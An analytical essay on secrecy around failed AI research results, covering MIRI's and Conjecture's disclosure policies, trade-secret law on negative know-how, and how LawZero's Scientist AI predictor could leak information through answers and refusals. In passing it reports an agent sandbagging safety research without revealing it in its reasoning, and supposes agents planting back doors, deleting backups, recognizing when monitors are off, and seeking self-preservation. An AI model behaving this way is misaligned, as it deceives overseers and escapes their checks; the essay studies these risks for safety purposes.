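The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies how to make very capable AI pursue the goals its designers intend. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced in the institute's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

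Soares's main worry was that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. He compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds in place of single numbers, makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop neural networks that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though the theory alone cannot do this. If MIRI's insights resembled interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. If they resembled probability theory, publishing them might help others build powerful AI that nobody could control. It could take years to find out which, so Soares favored long delays before publishing.

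Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be risky to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. He doubted that outsiders would gain much from unfinished ideas anyway.

Secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. Soares conceded that the longer MIRI held a finding back, the more likely someone else was to duplicate the work. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, thought the experiment was useful because it would show what such a policy leads to, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

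Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the secret research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a basis for controllable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because it thought time was running out, though some of its researchers still hoped to rescue the project.

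Another research group could do very little with this verdict. Soares admitted the failure but did not describe the designs that MIRI had tried, so others could repeat them without knowing it. The failure is also weak evidence against the general approach, because it has three possible causes.

Conjecture, an AI company that also works on alignment, published stricter rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and staff should discuss it aloud rather than in writing where possible. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including its leaders.

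The reason for the lists is that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them do. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. If only five people knew a secret and each was 95% reliable, it would stay secret 77% of the time. These figures treat employees as independent, so they are a little too low if employees monitor one another.

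Conjecture's examples of dangerous information all concern methods for training networks faster, including the fact that the company is interested in a known method. None concerns a method that fails. But under the company's policy, new projects that might make AI more capable start out secret, and everything about a secret project is secret unless the project's members agree otherwise. A failure in such a project would therefore stay secret too, even if nobody thought it dangerous.

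In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and would hold back some strategically sensitive work on generative AI for six months. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting, and that the new rules made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

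Some of the withheld results were negative. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back findings that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google still published its study of agent teams, including the failures it found, eight months after that report, so the rules evidently do not stop every negative result.

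### What secrecy costs other developers

Keeping quiet about an ordinary product that failed wastes competitors' money, but keeping quiet about a failed safeguard can put their users at risk, because other developers may go on relying on it. Safety researchers elsewhere may also spend months finding the same fault. Withholding a safeguard that works can also put users at risk, because a rival may release an equally capable model without it.

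*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for publishing what agents can and cannot do, along with minor design improvements that are hard to separate from the test results. People who build language models already know the models' weaknesses from daily use, so published tests mainly inform everyone else, including governments. Developers who underestimate their own systems may take too few precautions.

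According to the essay, such information will also speed up AI development, but part of the effect will probably reverse itself. Developers who make the easy improvements now will have fewer left to make later, so speeding up development by a day now might slow it by half a day in the future. That could even be a net benefit, since a day of preparation is worth more once AI is powerful. The essay puts the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harms, but describes this as a wild guess.

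The essay also considers agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because people can read and judge each step they take. But GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research has since shown that an agent can do worse work while its written reasoning reveals no obvious decision to hold back. This weakens the case for welcoming faster progress on agents and gives developers more reason to tell each other when an agent goes wrong.

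MIRI and the essay disagree less than they seem to, because they discuss different kinds of findings. MIRI was looking for new theory, which might have led to methods that nobody else was considering. A report that existing agents lose track of long tasks contains no such theory, and most people who use agents would discover the problem within a week.

### Negative know-how in law

"Negative know-how" is lawyers' term for commercially valuable knowledge of what does not work, and American law gives it some protection. Most states base their rules on a model law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985). Under the act, information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A comment on this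 definition gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which "could be of great value to a competitor." An older definition covered only secrets that a business used continuously, which excluded this kind of research.

The protection is narrow. A competitor that runs the same experiment and gets the same failure has done nothing wrong, and can protect the result as its own secret. If someone does steal a secret, the drafters wanted courts to forbid its use only until the thief's head start is gone. If a rival could have tested a failed agent design in a week, the head start is about a week, far less time than a lawsuit takes.

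A harder problem is that engineers cannot forget their failures when they change jobs. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) defends legal protection for dead ends, but asks how an employee can be expected to stay silent while a new team pursues one. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer who represented Uber, wonders whether an engineer would break the law just by shaking his head when colleagues ask about an approach he knows will fail. Deliberately repeating the old mistakes may not be safe either. The attorney Charles Tait Graves has suggested that an engineer who does so may accidentally use the former employer's successful methods.

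Even if an engineer tells a new employer about a failure, the former employer will rarely find out. Companies that copy a working product tend to leave evidence. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a software case in which the copy had the same bugs as the original. But a company that skips an experiment because it knows the idea failed elsewhere looks the same as one that never thought of the idea. According to Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War*, companies do not sue over negative information alone, because without missing files they could hardly detect the loss, let alone prove it.

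Companies occasionally reveal that they benefit from knowing what failed. Neovasc, a medical device company, told its shareholders in a presentation that its close knowledge of "what has and has not worked so far" in developing valves gave it a competitive advantage. A jury later considered the presentation as evidence in a trade secret case against the company, according to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025).

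Courts have seldom ruled directly on the question. Pritt, writing in 2018, found only one California appeals court that had considered negative trade secrets. That court protected a list showing which businesses had not signed up for a company's services, because the list also revealed which businesses had. Pritt proposes making this the general rule, so that a failure is protected only if it reveals a success. The rule would favor Uber, but it also fits the arithmetic of pruning, since a single failure reveals a success only when very few designs remain.

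Economists and lawyers disagree more about who should benefit from failures than about whether failures are valuable. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, point out that secrecy removes one reason for companies to delay research, since they can no longer wait to learn from a rival's failure, as drug companies seem to have done. But it also leaves every company to discover the same dead ends. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, would leave the law as it is and have competitors sign contracts to share what has failed. Robert Milligan, a trade secrets attorney, sees some merit in sharing but asked Courthouse News how managers would justify it to shareholders.

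### Waymo v. Uber

The best-known dispute over negative know-how began in February 2017, when Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Partial Summary Judgment* (2017) describes evidence that Waymo's star engineer, Anthony Levandowski, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files just before he left to start his own company. Uber bought that company and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

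One of the eight trade secrets that Waymo took to trial against Uber was negative. Waymo said it had spent $50 million learning which approaches did not work, and that Uber would now know where not to invest. The secret's details never became public.

The failures cost Waymo $50 million, but knowing about them may have been worth much less to Uber. Uber would have saved the full amount only if it had been certain to try all the same approaches at the same cost. If there was a 40% chance of that, and a 60% chance that it would have tried none of them, the expected saving was $20 million. The American Bar Association's *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* observes that courts have no market price to use, because companies do not normally sell their failures.

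Supporters of protection often cite Thomas Edison, who tried many materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb. James Pooley, an expert on trade secrets, told Courthouse News that a competitor who learned anything about the failed materials could have caught up completely without investing, but that is an exaggeration. Suppose there were 20,000 candidate materials and only one worked. A competitor who knew of 10,000 failures would still have to test about 5,000 more on average, half as many as without that information.

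Pooley's stronger argument is about incentives. He says that more than 90% of research spending goes toward learning what does not work, and asks why a company would pay for that if an employee could take the results to a competitor. But the law professor Orly Lobel considers it wasteful to make engineers forget what they know, and another legal scholar, Laura Pedraza-Farina, argues that difficult technologies advance much faster when companies tell one another which approaches failed.

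Uber's attorney Arturo Gonzalez gave an example that is more relevant to "unsafe" verdicts. An engineer learns at one company that a surgical robot will hit a nerve if it moves left, and at her next job her boss asks her to make a similar robot move left. Gonzalez argued that she must be free to warn him, since a patient could otherwise be paralyzed. He expected courts to find such cases easier than those where the only loss is money. An engineer who knows that an agent design deletes customers' backups would have a similar reason to speak up.

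The judge, William Alsup, was skeptical of making engineers forget what they had learned. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Failures Are Valuable IP*, he asked whether an engineer was "really supposed to get a frontal lobotomy" before the next job. Pritt reports that Alsup still planned to tell the jury that expensive research into what fails could be a trade secret, unless it had become part of an engineer's general skills or had been published. He left the jury to decide whether an engineer's knowledge was general skill or a trade secret.

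The companies settled for $245 million in Uber stock after four days of trial in February 2018, before the jury reached a verdict. Alsup had accepted early on that Levandowski took the files, but Waymo never proved that their contents reached Uber. The settlement covered the whole dispute, so it does not show what the negative secret was worth or whether Waymo would have won that claim.

### xAI v. OpenAI

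AI companies have since fought over departing staff in the same federal court. In September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its employees to obtain secrets about Grok, including source code and xAI's methods for launching data centers (Claims Journal, 2025). Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. xAI alleged that two of them had copied source code and other confidential material.

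Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to the eight departures, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). California, unlike some states, does not let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job, and possessing a secret is not in itself an offense there. xAI would have had to show that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets, or encouraged the employees to take them.

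xAI's second attempt centered on a presentation that one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains, she considered it routine to ask candidates about past projects, and warned that employers might otherwise face liability whenever they did so.

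The secrets described in reports of xAI's case against OpenAI are things that worked. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* lists Grok's source code, the code xAI used to run its models, and a plan for expanding its data centers. None of the reports mentions a claim about negative know-how, so the rulings do not settle how a court would treat one.

Lin's reasoning still matters for failures, because "What did you try that didn't work?" is an ordinary interview question, and a candidate could answer it in one sentence without taking any files. An employer that asked it would probably be safe under her approach, as long as it didn't press for confidential details.

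If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote Beck Reed Riden's analysis, doubts that anyone outside OpenAI could trace a stolen file to a particular ability of a finished model. She suggests looking for implausibly fast progress. In an earlier case, a former executive of the self-driving car company WeRide founded a rival, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after he left. The court took this speed as a sign that the rival had used WeRide's code.

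Speed is much weaker evidence that a company has skipped dead ends, because a company can also find a working design quickly by luck. In the example of 100 designs of which four work, nearly one search in five succeeds within the first five trials without any knowledge of a competitor's failures.

### How long a failure stays secret

If the law offers little protection, a company has to rely on its employees to keep its secrets, and they often change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures in Nolan's article. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to two.

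Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. If so, rules meant to keep knowledge from competitors helped push people with that knowledge to join them. Current and former employees also blamed departures on low morale and better offers elsewhere, and some researchers disliked the company's shift from open-ended science toward products.

Suppose 20 people know that a design fails, and each has a 5% chance per year of joining a competitor. The chance that at least one does so is 40% within six months and 64% within a year. Even without meaning to reveal anything, that person may steer a new team away from the design by not proposing it or by sounding doubtful when someone else does.

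Competitors may also find the failure themselves. Good ideas about language models often occur to several people at once. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, prompting a model to reason step by step, now called chain of thought, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. OpenAI's staff had discussed it earlier. Popular ideas that fail probably turn up just as often, although they leave fewer records.

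A developer loses less when a competitor rediscovers its secret failure than when a competitor rediscovers its secret success. Once a competitor finds a method that works, the developer has lost its advantage. But a competitor that rediscovers a dead end has already spent the time and resources that knowing about the failure would have saved. A leak removes the developer's advantage only if it reaches the competitor before the competitor runs the experiment.

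Not every failure is worth hiding. If all competitors would try a design and the test takes two days, rivals will learn that it fails within the week. Secrecy gains the most time when rivals are likely to run the same experiment and it is slow, such as a training run that occupies thousands of chips for three months.

How quickly rivals catch up might suggest how long secrets last. Suppose benchmark scores show that the best model with downloadable weights is three months behind the best publicly available closed models. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months, so by the time a paper is released, downloadable models might already have the abilities it describes.

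But those three months would be a difference in test scores, and leaks are only one way to close such a gap. The follower may have done its own research, read published papers or trained its model on a leader's answers, as developers did with DeepSeek's R1. Two companies that shared no information and improved at the same rate would also be three months apart if one had started three months later. Comparisons of publicly available models also leave out unreleased ones, so the leaders' real advantage may be longer.

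How far a company lags behind a rival reveals little about whether it knows of the rival's failures. A company that knew all of the rival's failed designs could still be three months behind because it had fewer chips, and one that knew none of them could catch up by copying the designs that work.

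## A predictor that can be asked whether an agent design is safe

A company can hide a design's failure because it holds the only record of the experiment. It would lose that control if an AI system could predict how agent designs will behave, because anyone allowed to query the system could get a negative result about a design that nobody has built. What competitors learn would then depend on which questions the system answers and how it answers them.

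### How Scientist AI would answer

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to very capable agents, which they expect to seek self-preservation and power whatever their goals. The system would have two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

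Suppose someone describes an agent design to the system and asks how likely the agent is to delete its backups within a month. The system assigns 70% probability to a theory that implies a 10% chance of deletion, and 30% to the only other theory, which implies a 60% chance. Its output is the weighted average, 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

Scientist AI would have no goals and would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help scientists with research and to block agents' actions when the risk of harm is too high. They also want researchers to ask it whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. An untrusted agent asked to design a safe one might propose code with a hidden back door. Research into safe agent designs would produce many "unsafe" verdicts, with reasons.

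### What LawZero has built and said

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the system. LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading models.

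The chipmaker Nvidia donated computing power to LawZero in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, which LawZero will spend on more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). Scientist AI is still under development.

LawZero's main publication since the original proposal is a theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It argues that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Separate code, the Scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. The argument covers harm that originates in the predictor, but not harm by people who misuse an honest one.

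LawZero publishes its research, and its website describes what Scientist AI is for but not who will be allowed to query it. Bengio has acknowledged that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. He told *Fortune* that LawZero had therefore recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

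### Finding a design by asking questions

Suppose a rival has 100 designs and knows that exactly one works. Trying them in random order takes 50.5 trials on average. If the rival can ask a reliable predictor whether the working design is in a particular half, each answer rules out half the remaining designs. The application of this search to Scientist AI and the numerical examples that follow are inferences from the system's design.

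| Questions asked | Designs left | Average trials still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 or 13 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

All seven answers can be negative. The rival might learn that nothing works in a group of 50 designs, then in groups of 25, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Those answers rule out 99 designs, so the remaining one must work, even though none of the answers was about it. A company that published only its negative results could reveal a success in the same way.

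The advantage of asking questions grows with the number of possible designs. In the earlier five-choice example, a rival would need 512.5 trials on average to find the working design among 1,024, but only ten questions, two for each choice. The rival doesn't need a list of designs, since it can ask whether the working one uses several agents or keeps a long-term memory.

Seven questions are enough only if the predictor can identify the design that works. If it has no information about which one does, it will give each half a 50% chance of containing it, and the rival will learn nothing. A predictor trained only on public data can reveal only what those data imply, though this may be far more than the rival could have worked out alone. If a company also trains the predictor on its own test records, the answers may reveal the company's secrets.

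Scientist AI would answer with probabilities, which can reveal more than a "yes" or "no". Suppose the rival has designs numbered from 1 to 100, and exactly one works. It could ask for the probability that a roll of a fair 100-sided die will be no higher than the working design's number. A predictor that is certain design 37 works must answer 37%, so the rival can identify the design with a single question.

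### Why a refusal gives the answer away

An obvious precaution is to refuse when the answer would be dangerous. In the 2025 proposal, a second copy of Scientist AI judges whether a question or its answer is too risky. The 2026 paper turns this into a formula that compares the probability of harm if the Scaffold releases an answer with the probability if it refuses. It compares them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If releasing an answer would raise that probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a Scaffold with a limit of 0.5 would refuse.

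Under this rule, whether the Scaffold refuses depends on the answer, so a refusal reveals the answer. Suppose only one of the 100 designs can break into a well-defended network, and the rival asks about each in turn. The Scaffold returns "no" 99 times and refuses once. The refusal identifies the dangerous design as clearly as a "yes" would. The rival can also ask about groups and treat each refusal as a "yes", so it still needs only seven questions. Withholding the negative answers and releasing the positive ones would fail for the same reason.

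The formula can miss this problem because it measures harm relative to refusing. If the rival understands what a refusal means, refusing and answering both raise the chance of harm to 2%. The difference is zero, so the formula allows the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also set a limit for the system as a whole, comparing it with a system that refuses every question. A system that always refuses reveals nothing about any particular design, so this comparison would count the harm that selective refusals cause. But the rule for single answers does not guarantee that a system stays within the limit, so its developer has to check or assume that it does.

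The risk of harm can also build up across answers that are each acceptable. Seven answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 are all within a limit of 0.5 per answer, but if their effects add up, they raise the log-odds by 0.7, which roughly doubles a 1% chance of harm. The 2026 paper suggests preventing this by spreading a fixed risk budget over all the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

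### Rules that reveal less

The Scaffold's refusals would not reveal the answer if they depended only on the question. For example, it could refuse every question about whether an agent can break into networks, whatever the answer. A refusal about design 37 would then look just like a refusal about design 36. Under the 2026 paper's proposal, the Scaffold would follow explicit rules that outsiders can audit. Publishing this rule would do little damage, because knowing it would not help a rival interpret a refusal.

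Whoever decides which questions to ban must do so without seeing the predictor's answers. If LawZero banned questions about agents that rewrite their own instructions because the predictor had rated them as powerful, the ban would reveal to rivals that this class of agents is powerful. A rival could also get around a ban by asking about parts of a design, such as whether its planner can find a path through a maze of locked machines.

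Safety research loses a lot of useful information, because one dangerous answer blocks 99 harmless ones. A researcher looking for agents that cannot break into networks would get no help. Refusing can also be the riskier choice. If researchers ask whether a monitoring program misses certain attacks and get no answer, companies may keep relying on a program that does not work. The 2026 formula is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues say that exceptions need separate analysis.

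Coarse answers would limit how much each question reveals. If the Scaffold rounded probabilities to the nearest 10%, the question about the die would narrow 100 designs to about ten, and a second question could find the right one. In general, q questions with m possible answers each can distinguish at most m^q designs, so seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 128. If refusals depend on the answer, they count as a third possible answer, and five questions can distinguish up to 243.

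The predictor could still calculate exact probabilities internally. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a system that does this but reports a set of values, so its training can still reward accurate point predictions. That system is designed to handle predictions that influence their own outcomes, not to keep secrets, but the Scaffold could use the same separation to make answers less precise.

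Rounding to the nearest 10% would hide the small probabilities that safety researchers often need. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day will cause harm about once every ten days if the risk is 0.01% per task, and about ten times a day if it is 1%, but both risks would be rounded to zero.

A limit on the number of questions must be very tight to protect a small design space. With 100 designs, the first question saves a rival 25 trials and the first three save almost 44. A limit works better with a million designs, since three yes-or-no answers would still leave about 125,000. But rivals could get around it by opening several accounts or pooling their answers. The predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, so it could not detect this. The Scaffold would have to keep that record, which the 2026 paper allows.

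Such a limit would also make Scientist AI useless as a guardrail, because a guardrail has to assess every important action an agent takes. In the 2026 paper's example of a mental-health chatbot, 100 users each have 100 conversation turns that matter for safety, so the guardrail makes 10,000 assessments. If guardrails were exempt from the limit, a user could still ask questions by proposing one action after another and seeing which ones the guardrail blocks.

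The developer could instead let only its own staff use the predictor. Staff would get precise answers and full explanations, and strangers would learn nothing directly. But outside researchers and regulators could not check the answers, and other companies' safety teams would repeat work they could have avoided by using the predictor. Staff who change jobs would also take what they know with them.

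Restricting access to the predictor would fit poorly with LawZero's aim of making AI a global public good. It would also offer little protection if LawZero persuades AI companies to train similar systems, since each company could query its own predictor without limits.

Of these rules, only the one based on the question alone prevents someone who can still ask questions from learning anything from a refusal. Its drawbacks would be smaller if LawZero applied it to the public and gave vetted outside researchers fuller access. That would require trusting more people with the answers, but it would let someone other than the developer find mistakes.

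### When "is it safe?" reveals "does it work?"

A developer might hope to answer questions about safety while refusing questions about performance. Whether this protects anything depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 10 of 100 designs work, and the predictor labels each one safe or unsafe:

| Cause of harm | Designs labeled unsafe | Of these, designs that work | Chance that an unsafe design works |
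|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses file names | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| The agent gets around access controls | 10 | 8 | 80% |

In the first case, a rival learns nothing about performance from the label, because designs that work and designs that don't are equally likely to confuse file names. In the second case, getting around access controls takes much the same skill as the job itself, so an "unsafe" label raises the chance that the design works from 10% to 80%, and a "safe" label lowers it to about 2%. How a rival uses this information depends on whether it wants to avoid the danger or exploit it.

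A published "unsafe" verdict suggests that a developer thought the design was worth testing, which is some evidence that it works. But anyone can ask a predictor about any design, including a hopeless one, so a request is only weak evidence that the design works.

To separate safety from performance, a researcher could ask, "If this agent did its job well, how likely is it that it would get around its access controls?" The answer would not depend on whether the agent can do the job. Scientist AI could handle hypothetical questions like this one, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that its guardrail should reject a question whose premise is extremely unlikely, because the answer can be unreliable. The researcher could therefore infer from a rejection that the agent almost certainly cannot do its job, which is a "fails" verdict.

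The predictor's explanation can reveal a design's performance even when the safety label does not. For example, "Unsafe, because it learns to recognize when the monitor is off" describes an ability that a rival may want. Safety researchers can use the same explanation to see what to fix, so removing it would make the verdict much less useful to its intended users.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar designs

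Errors make searching by repeated questions less effective because one wrong answer sends the rival into the wrong half of the remaining designs. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, all seven are right about 70% of the time. If the rival first tries the design the search ends on and, when that fails, tries the others in random order, it needs about 16 trials on average, still far fewer than 50.5. The average rises to about 39 if each answer has an 82% chance of being right, which was the accuracy of the best language model in Bansal and colleagues' test of machine-learning predictions.

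A rival could do better by checking for errors along the way. Dividing the designs into different groups might expose a mistake, but repeating a question would not, because Scientist AI would give the same answer.

A predictor can also give contradictory answers when a question is divided in different ways. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that at least one design in a group of 48 is safe, but a 15% chance that at least one design in half of that group is. Both can't be right, because every design in the half is also in the full group. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines a related fault in current language models. It compares their direct answer to a question with the average they give when they consider the possible explanations separately, as in the example of the deleted backups. Earlier research found that language models violate simple rules of probability.

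LawZero's training method penalizes such inconsistencies, and a well-trained Scientist AI should give the same answer either way. Until it does, a developer seeking approval for an agent could try several versions of the safety question and report the most favorable answer.

The predictor may be least reliable where developers most want its help, on agent designs unlike anything in its training data. The 2026 paper's argument for accuracy covers the questions people typically ask and allows for overconfident answers to rare ones, and a question about such a design is likely to be rare. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment enters new territory. An overconfident "no" would be a mistaken negative result, and every developer that asked about the design would receive it.

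More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the best conclusion its data supports, but would not supply missing data. Training could also miss a good theory. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. It recommends giving the predictor every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would help with designs that resemble existing ones, but perhaps not with an agent whose behavior no existing theory explains.

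When the predictor's uncertainty is detectable, Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter safety threshold, so the Scaffold would refuse more often. Each refusal would then reveal less about which designs are dangerous. If the Scaffold refused to discuss the one dangerous design and nine unfamiliar but harmless ones, a rival looking for the dangerous design would need 5.5 trials on average instead of one. But safety researchers would get no answers about the nine harmless designs, which are the ones they understood least.
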